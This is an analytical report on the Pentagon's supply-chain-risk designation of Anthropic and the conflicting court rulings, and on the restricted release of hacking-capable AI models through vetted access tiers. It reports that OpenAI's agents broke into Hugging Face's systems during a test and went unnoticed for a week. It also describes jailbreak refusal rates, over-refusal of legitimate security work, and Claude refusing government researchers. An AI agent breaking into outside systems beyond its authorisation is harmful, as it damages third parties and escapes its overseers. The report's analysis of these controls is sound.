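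### Declining to buy and barring others

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can cancel the contract, let it run out, or insist on "any lawful use" in the next one. It can also choose another supplier, in which case the first loses only one customer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

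The measures against Anthropic went further. Suppose an aerospace company makes radar for the Pentagon and engines for airlines, and its engineers use Claude for both. If the Pentagon only stops buying Claude, the engineers can keep using it for both. If the Pentagon excludes Anthropic from its supply chain, they must stop using Claude on the radar but can still use it on the engines. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's declaration of 27 February would have required the company to end all its business with Anthropic or give up its military contracts. President Trump's order of the same day applied to every federal agency, including those outside defence.

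A good argument for the exclusion is that, if the Pentagon does not want Anthropic's limits in its radar, it makes little difference whether it buys Claude directly or a contractor builds Claude into the radar. But that argument doesn't cover the airline engines. Lin called Hegseth's declaration a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on a company through the firms that deal with it, and ruled that he had no legal authority to make it.

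The exclusion also covers more than the argument for it justifies. An engineer who used Claude to proofread the radar manual would have to stop, although neither of Anthropic's limits concerns proofreading. The Pentagon relied on a rarely used statute. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels instead.

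### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws when he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets him exclude a supplier from defence purchases involving national security systems, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets the head of an agency keep a supplier's information technology out of the agency's purchases and its contractors' work. Challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

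The courts disagreed from the start. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. But they agreed to hear the case quickly.

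The same three judges decided it on 25 September. Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Neomi Rao joined it, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Republican presidents nominated all three judges. Trump nominated Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush nominated Henderson.

| Question | Lin, on Section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
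| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes, and Anthropic had none | No |
| Did the Pentagon have good reason to fear for Claude's reliability? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Could the government act first and hear Anthropic afterwards? | No | Yes |

The first two answers are compatible because Congress worded the laws differently. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about motive, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The other answers are much harder to reconcile because both judgments concern the same dispute and largely the same officials.

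### Whether training a model to refuse is "manipulation"

Under Section 4713, a supply-chain risk is the danger that any person will sabotage a product, "maliciously" add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product, and so interfere with how it works. Anthropic argued that this list describes enemies and saboteurs. The company had trained some refusals into Claude openly, and had told the Pentagon which uses it would not allow.

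Katsas gave "manipulate" a broader meaning. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the word appears twice in the definition, once for what a person does to the product and once for the effect on how it works, and that the majority did not think the word always implied bad intent. Anthropic decides what Claude will refuse and trains it accordingly, so on this reading the company manipulates Claude's design and operation. Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". He called the manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

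The wording partly supports him. Congress wrote "any person" here but "an adversary" in Section 3252, and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the four acts listed. The law's purpose also partly supports him, because a soldier whose software refuses an order in battle is in the same danger whether the programmer was a spy or a pacifist.

Henderson interpreted "otherwise manipulate" in light of the rest of the list. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those before it. A law against "knives, daggers or other weapons" might not cover a tank. She therefore thought the phrase meant subversive or deceptive acts similar to sabotage. If it covered any control over how a product works, Congress would hardly have needed to mention sabotage. In her view, a contractor that enforces its limits in an "honest and upfront" way is not the kind of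 danger Congress meant, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026).

Her reading seems better because the majority's has no obvious stopping point. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could call that company a supply-chain risk because it could "deny" the government the use of a product. The same would be true of any company that sends out updates, including OpenAI, which runs and updates classifiers on the models it supplies to the Pentagon.

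The majority could answer that meeting the definition is only the first step. Hegseth also had to find that excluding Anthropic was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But the court did not examine the second finding very strictly. It accepted that he could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of checking each system that used Claude, a reason that most officials who wanted to exclude a supplier could also give.

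Anthropic had argued that cancelling its contract would have been enough, and that the designation branded it a threat to the country. The majority replied that a cancellation for the same stated reasons would have damaged its reputation just as much, and noted that Anthropic's reported value had since risen above $900 billion. That rise is weak evidence that the designation did no harm, since investors may have valued Anthropic even more highly without it. An ordinary cancellation would also have left contractors free to use Claude in their Pentagon work.

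### The evidence that Claude was unreliable

The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon's fears more weight than Lin did. It required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin also accepted that she owed the government deference, but she found little to defer to, because its entire justification was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures.

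According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency and that Anthropic had said a possible Pentagon operation would breach Claude's terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result.

The refusals were presumably the ones at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the government's lawyers cited repeatedly in Lin's court. Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. The agency was also using the commercial version of Claude, so the incident is weak evidence of how often the Pentagon's version would refuse.

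Accounts of the second incident differ. In RedState's version, which is milder than Steptoe's, Anthropic raised concerns about an operation that press reports identified as the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and an objection could not have changed the installed model.

The Pentagon's remaining worry was about models Anthropic had not yet delivered. Katsas wrote that it "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract. This fear is more plausible than the fear of secret sabotage, because Anthropic had openly opposed two uses. But a refusal would endanger troops only if the Pentagon's own tests had missed it, which could happen with any company's model. The government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology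 was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

The rulings differ on this point partly because the judges asked different questions. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product and found none. The D.C. Circuit asked whether Claude might fail to do something the Pentagon wanted, and the answer was bound to be yes.

### Speech or a contract dispute

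The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for what they say, and this protection extends to companies that sell to it. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that officials acted because of its public statements about AI safety. If they acted only because it would not sign the contract, its retaliation claim would fail.

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and wanted to make a public example of it for its "arrogance". Officials had complained that the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and gave this as a reason not to trust it. She also pointed out that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, and that the government later discussed working with it on Mythos, its most powerful model. Neither would make sense if officials really thought that Anthropic would sabotage its own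 software.

The D.C. Circuit majority used similar facts to reach the opposite conclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and the Pentagon had kept seeking the company's business after Amodei published articles calling for limits. The majority therefore thought that Anthropic was excluded because it refused to accept "all lawful uses". It also thought that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier for refusing a term the Pentagon considers essential.

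Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, because signing would probably have spared the company, whatever Amodei had written. The refusal to sign best explains why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but anger at the company's public stance best explains the wider measures. Trump called the company's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs", and keeping Claude out of every civilian agency does nothing to make military software reliable. If so, Lin was right about the declaration and the president's order, which the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing, though the Section 4713 exclusion is a closer case.

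### Acting first and listening later

The judges also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to answer before the government acted. The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give that chance before it takes away something the law protects, but if the matter is urgent, the government can sometimes give it afterwards.

Lin found no urgency, and she ruled that the procedural errors the Pentagon conceded under Section 3252 were not harmless. The D.C. Circuit majority, however, accepted that Hegseth needed to act quickly and thought that a hearing beforehand "would not have affected" his decision. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes those words from Anthropic's later petition.

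Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its opening brief that it received a notice on 4 March but did not receive the determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. It could then ask the Pentagon to reconsider. The court's docket shows that the Pentagon had answered by 4 June, three months after the exclusion began.

The Pentagon's claim of urgency is hard to accept because, under its own timetable, the military kept using Claude for months. Giving Anthropic a few weeks to reply would have disrupted nothing. And if a hearing could not have changed Hegseth's mind, there is reason to doubt that the later review had much value either.

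### Which restrictions are in force

Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic and cancelled the Section 3252 designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). Her judgment did not cover the Section 4713 exclusion, which the D.C. Circuit's decision left in place.

| Measure | Status after the two rulings |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon removes Claude from its own systems (Section 4713) | In force |
| Contractors may not use Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon (Section 4713) | In force |
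| Exclusion from contracts for national security systems (Section 3252) | Lin cancelled it |
| Military contractors may have no dealings with Anthropic (Hegseth's declaration) | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology (Trump's order) | Lin ruled it unlawful, though some agencies won on claims against them because they had not acted or had taken only interim steps |

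A civilian agency can therefore buy Claude, but it does not have to. The aerospace company can use Claude for its airline engines.

The position of its radar engineers is less certain. A standard clause in federal contracts forbids them to use excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review asks whether that would include an accounting program that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports the work. The Pentagon has also suggested that contractors are not allowed to use Anthropic's products on certain systems even outside its contracts. Steptoe thinks this may exceed the Pentagon's powers.

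Steptoe reported in October that the Pentagon had still not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the ban broadly. Contractors have instead received individual contract changes and requests to certify that they don't use Claude. Some may stop using Claude company-wide because that is simpler than working out what the ban covers. The exclusion would then have some of the effect of the boycott that Lin ruled unlawful.

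### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court reconsider its ruling. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice that the Act requires, that the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority had ignored clear evidence of retaliation. Anthropic warned that American companies could now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, Varona reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026).

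Most of the outside briefs in the case have supported Anthropic. Before the September ruling, supporting briefs came from former military leaders, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity, and four technology trade associations. The trade associations' support is particularly informative because they represent companies that might have been expected to welcome a competitor's exclusion. On 20 October former CIA director Leon Panetta, former security officials and Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case, arguing that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and conforms with Catholic teaching (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026).

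The main outside support for the Pentagon has come from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer filed a brief in April. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he agreed with Lin that the words "national security" should not end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This concern is serious and would justify replacing Anthropic, but it is a weaker reason to restrict what contractors use for tasks that the limits do not affect.

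In November the institute opposed a rehearing and cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). The government filed its opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions broad enough for the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with a ruling that could apply to almost any software supplier.

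*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case. Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. His prediction could easily be wrong, because three cases are a small sample and appeals courts seldom rehear cases. The exclusion was still in force when he published the prediction on 20 November.

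### What another supplier would risk

Suppose a smaller AI company earns $20 million a year from the Pentagon and $300 million from businesses that also work for the Pentagon. If the government can only stop buying from the company, a limit puts $20 million at risk. If the government can also exclude the company from its contractors' military work, and a fifth of the $300 million depends on that work, the limit puts $80 million at risk. The company might lose more if cautious customers dropped its model entirely.

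If Lin's reasoning alone survived, the company would be closer to the first position. The government could not treat an honest refusal as the act of an adversary, or punish the company for defending its limits in public. But her First Amendment ruling depended heavily on what officials had said and written. A future secretary who kept quiet about a supplier's politics and wrote a careful memorandum before acting would be harder to defeat in court. Anthropic also waited nearly six months for Lin's final judgment, and a smaller company might not get an early suspension of the measures or survive without one.

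The D.C. Circuit's ruling puts the company in the second position. A good motive, open disclosure and years of approved use would not protect it, because Anthropic had all of these. The most obvious way to reduce the risk is to accept "all lawful uses" from the start. A company could also stay out of military work, but its other customers might still use its model in their own military work, and the Pentagon could exclude it for that reason.

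The ruling may also discourage the kinds of limit that work best. Katsas based his reading of "manipulate" on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, so a supplier might decide it is safer to put a limit only in the contract, where the Pentagon could break it unseen. Even then, the supplier would not be guaranteed to avoid exclusion, because the majority also treated refusing an essential contract term as a reason for it.

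A supplier could still persuade the Pentagon to sign a contract that includes a limit, as OpenAI says it has done. That should help as long as the Pentagon is content with the terms. But the Pentagon had been using Claude under Anthropic's two limits since March 2025 when it demanded their removal. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it could make the same demand of OpenAI, backed by the same threat.

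## Restricted release of AI models with advanced hacking ability

In April 2026, less than six weeks after Hegseth called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers, only to selected organisations that would use it to make software safer. This excluded nearly all of Anthropic's customers. Mythos Preview ran on systems where Anthropic could cut off a customer's access, unlike the Pentagon's copies of Claude.

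### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Nearly all software contains flaws, some of which let an attacker crash a computer, steal its data or take control of it. Finding such a flaw and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, used to require rare skill. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

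This ability helps both defenders and attackers. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can send users a patch that fixes it, but a criminal who finds the flaw first can attack everyone who uses the product. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and it wanted defenders to start work before attackers had them. It did not plan to sell Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

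The programme, Project Glasswing, began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

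On 2 June Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies, to Project Glasswing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also had access.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week later Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that blocked hacking work useful to both attackers and defenders. Mythos 5 had fewer of these blocks, and only vetted organisations could use it. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), an Anthropic manager said the company was being deliberately conservative, so Fable 5 would also block some legitimate security work.

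On 22 May, Anthropic wrote in a progress report on Glasswing that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It released Fable 5 only eighteen days later. Anthropic may have been close to finishing the safeguards in May, but it was also losing its lead over OpenAI.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, DW reported. Anthropic blocked everyone to be sure that it was complying, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It now handed some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026). The limits meant to keep hackers from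 using Fable 5 therefore also restricted ordinary programmers.

By the autumn, Anthropic was mostly restricting who could use its models without safeguards, rather than who could use the models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, as the same underlying model. In one of the company's hacking tests, Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Anyone who got past the safeguards on Opus 5.5 would therefore have a hacking tool about as good as Mythos 5.1. In April, outsiders had no access to Mythos Preview, which is a much stronger barrier than a safeguard such as a classifier.

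### OpenAI's vetted access and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had started vetting security workers before Mythos Preview appeared. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that checked people's identities and then let them do more security work without interruption. In April it added higher tiers, whose members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had fine-tuned for additional hacking abilities. The programme later became part of a set of security products called Daybreak.

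OpenAI created two main tiers in August, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for people who need to develop exploits or attack systems with the owner's permission. Test results in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) show how much the tiers differ. OpenAI gave its models a set of advanced requests, such as getting round a login or combining several flaws into one attack. These are the shares that each version completed:

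| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as the public gets it | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference to these requests because it removed only the outer safeguards that screen them. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse them, and Blue did not change that training. For the Red tier, OpenAI trained a separate model to refuse less. Blue still helped members with more ordinary work, such as analysing malware or investigating a break-in, which the screening had often blocked.

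GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking under its safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed the release in August because of these abilities. When it released Astra on 3 September, it made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests and gave only a small group of testers the full abilities. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

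Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. About one prohibited request in twelve still got through. An attack usually takes many requests, so someone relying on jailbreaks would be refused often and might attract OpenAI's attention before finishing. But a patient attacker could get some help from a model that OpenAI considers critically dangerous.

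Restricting which customers can use a model also doesn't limit the developer's own use of it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). One of the models involved was unreleased, so no rule about customers could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI paused new training for two weeks while it improved its monitoring and the isolation of its tests.

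### How the companies vet users

Both companies now run their vetting as a standing programme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which it expanded on 6 October, has three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers malware analysis, investigating break-ins and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
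- **Red Team Access** covers developing exploits and penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people. They need evidence of their work, such as professional certificates, public credit for finding a flaw or a redacted test report.
- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 people per organisation, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

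Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data to look for misuse. It may turn away organisations because of the country they work in, or because a government there could force them to hand over their access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, whereas its Pentagon policy allowed offensive cyber operations.

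OpenAI also checks identities and asks what the applicant intends to do. Its rules had become stricter for the newest models by late November. The following table compares what different users could get from the two companies at that time:

| User | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Fable 5.2, with advanced hacking work blocked | Astra, with standard safeguards |
| Vetted independent researcher | Mythos 5.2 for defensive work | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older models, but standard safeguards on Astra |
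| Vetted penetration-testing firm | Mythos 5.2 for exploits and authorised attacks | Fewer refusals on Astra, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Organisation with further approval | Mythos 5.2 for testing critical infrastructure | GPT-6 Cyber |

The researcher does noticeably worse at OpenAI. In September, OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced abilities through Daybreak Blue, the only tier open to individual applicants. Nearly three months later, Blue members still got the same refusals on Astra as the public unless they belonged to an organisation with Red approval.

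Vetting can't stop every misuse. An approved employee may act dishonestly, or a thief may steal an approved account. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Both companies therefore add security requirements. OpenAI makes individual members use physical security keys, and Anthropic requires organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days. Under Anthropic's rule, the criminals who used a stolen API key for about three weeks would have lost access within seven days.

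In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best organization to run large security projects like Glasswing. In November Anthropic was still vetting applicants itself, with the US government involved in the top tier, and a rejected applicant's only recourse was to apply again.

### How much time the restriction bought

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published some of the best evidence on how quickly other companies caught up. One of its tests simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. A model has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, which no earlier model had done. By May, a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3 of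 10.

Ten runs are too few to show that the model that scored 6 is better than the one that scored 3, but they do show that OpenAI had a model in the same class. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5, a general model, to the public with safeguards, so Anthropic's lead over a model that ordinary customers could use had lasted only a few weeks.

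The simulation is easier than a real attack on a well-run company because nobody is defending the network and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The results are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal could do.

Open-weight models matter more in the long run because their developers cannot withdraw them. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months after Opus 4.5, matched it on the short tasks but did worse on the long attack. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

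These models were also cheap to use and compliant. A full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when the testers asked again.

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warned against this prediction because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were much larger advances than earlier models had been. A later joint test by British and American government institutes supports the warning. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, The Decoder reported. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

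| Date in 2026 | What became available | Time since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview, for about 50 organisations | |
| April | GPT-5.5, for the public, with safeguards | Less than a month |
| 9 June | Fable 5, for the public, with hacking work blocked | 9 weeks |
| June | GLM-5.2, for anyone to download, but well short of Mythos Preview | 2 to 3 months |
| 3 September | Astra, with advanced hacking requests refused | 5 months |
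| 6 October | Mythos 5.1, for security workers who pass the checks, including individuals | 6 months |

Attackers skilled enough to get past a public model's safeguards therefore had to wait only a few weeks, but those who needed a model without effective safeguards had to wait much longer and were still waiting when the institutes tested Kimi K3.

Anthropic's restriction did not cause all of that longer delay, since open-weight developers would have been behind in any case. It mattered because Anthropic did not itself give attackers the ability during that time. The restriction may also have slowed competitors a little. Moonshot AI, which Anthropic had accused of distilling Claude through false accounts, would have found a model with about 50 approved customers much harder to copy.

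### Whether defenders used the time

Companies that examined their own software found many flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had together found more than 10,000 serious ones. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The Firefox fixes are particularly good evidence because they protect everyone who installs the update.

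Progress was much slower in open-source software. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. People then had to check that each one was real and report it to the project's maintainers, who had to design a patch. People had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious. Of these, 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as rated.

According to company figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), Anthropic had told maintainers about 1,596 flaws in 281 projects by 22 May, and they had patched 97. This was only six weeks after the launch, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

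Little had improved after nearly five months. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the number of possible flaws had risen to 26,153, while Anthropic's public list showed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's summary page showed 421 as fixed, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. Roughly 2,300 flaws on the list had been sent to maintainers and not withdrawn, so maintainers had patched about 9% or 18% of them, depending on which count is used. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but he took the numbers from Anthropic's records.

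He also found that Claude exaggerated how serious the flaws were. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The backlog is therefore less alarming than the headline numbers make it look, but overworked volunteers also spent time on reports that deserved less attention.

A patch does not end the danger either, because attackers can study it to work out what the flaw was and then attack computers whose owners have not installed it (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*). A hospital that updates its computers twice a year may be in more danger just after a patch comes out than before. To benefit fully from a head start, defenders have to find the flaw, patch it and get the patch installed before attackers have a comparable model.

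The delay seems to have helped large software companies considerably and volunteer projects much less. Giving Mythos Preview to more people would not have solved the volunteers' problem, because they lacked time to deal with the reports they already had. But it might have helped businesses that have their own engineers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale. Anthropic said they were quicker mainly because they were fixing their own code. More businesses could presumably have made similar progress with Mythos Preview, though wider access would also have given attackers more chances to steal it.

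### Who was left out

Restricted release lets an AI company decide which businesses get better protection than their competitors. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. The first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security to other companies and could presumably use their early access to win customers. Small security firms and local banks had no comparable opportunity.

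Anthropic had a reasonable case for starting with large companies. Billions of people use software from Apple, Google and Microsoft, so one patch can protect many who never had access to the model. Large companies also have the staff to handle thousands of reports. But a patch for Windows doesn't fix a flaw in software that a water company wrote for itself, and that company had to wait until at least June for access to the model.

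Both companies later tried to reach smaller organisations. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups including local governments, community banks and nonprofits. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. Anthropic also let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 without using the model directly. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask the model to write an exploit, so many more defenders can benefit from the model at much less risk.

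Many security workers were still frustrated. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many had faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Attackers can switch to open-weight models that rarely refuse, while defenders who want the best model have to wait for approval. In its latest guidance, Anthropic said reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

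### Marketing or scarce capacity

Some critics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger for publicity. InfoQ (2026) reported that online commenters compared Mythos Preview with GPT-2, which OpenAI partly withheld in 2019 and released in full later that year. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust data it would not release.

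He was right about the data, as Garrity's attempt to reconcile the figures later showed. He also had a point about finding flaws, since Anthropic itself says that generally available models can find large numbers of them. But AISI's tests and Mozilla's patches support the claim that Mythos Preview was a real advance when it appeared, particularly in carrying out a whole attack. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary. Anthropic surely benefited from the publicity, but the danger could still be real.

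Some people also suspected that Mythos Preview cost too much to run for Anthropic to offer it widely. Pricing gives this some support, since Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about two-thirds less than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview may well have needed much more computing, so a shortage of capacity could have been one reason Anthropic kept its customer list short in April.

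A shortage of computing capacity cannot explain what Anthropic did from June onwards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model and presumably need about the same computing, yet Anthropic sells Fable to anyone and Mythos only to people it has vetted. If Anthropic had been short of capacity, it could have raised the price or limited each customer's use without vetting anyone.

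## When a limit survives competition

A limit that lasts longer does not necessarily achieve more. Amazon has kept its pause on police facial recognition for more than six years, but most police forces could buy the same technology from another supplier, so the pause has achieved little. Anthropic kept models like Mythos Preview off general sale for only two months, but in that time Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

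### The cases side by side

| Limit | Who can change it? | Who can see a breach? | What follows a breach? | Can a refused user go elsewhere? | What does it cost the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ban on hacking | Anthropic | Anthropic, by monitoring accounts | Anthropic closes the account | Yes, including to open-weight models | Staff time and wrongly blocked customers |
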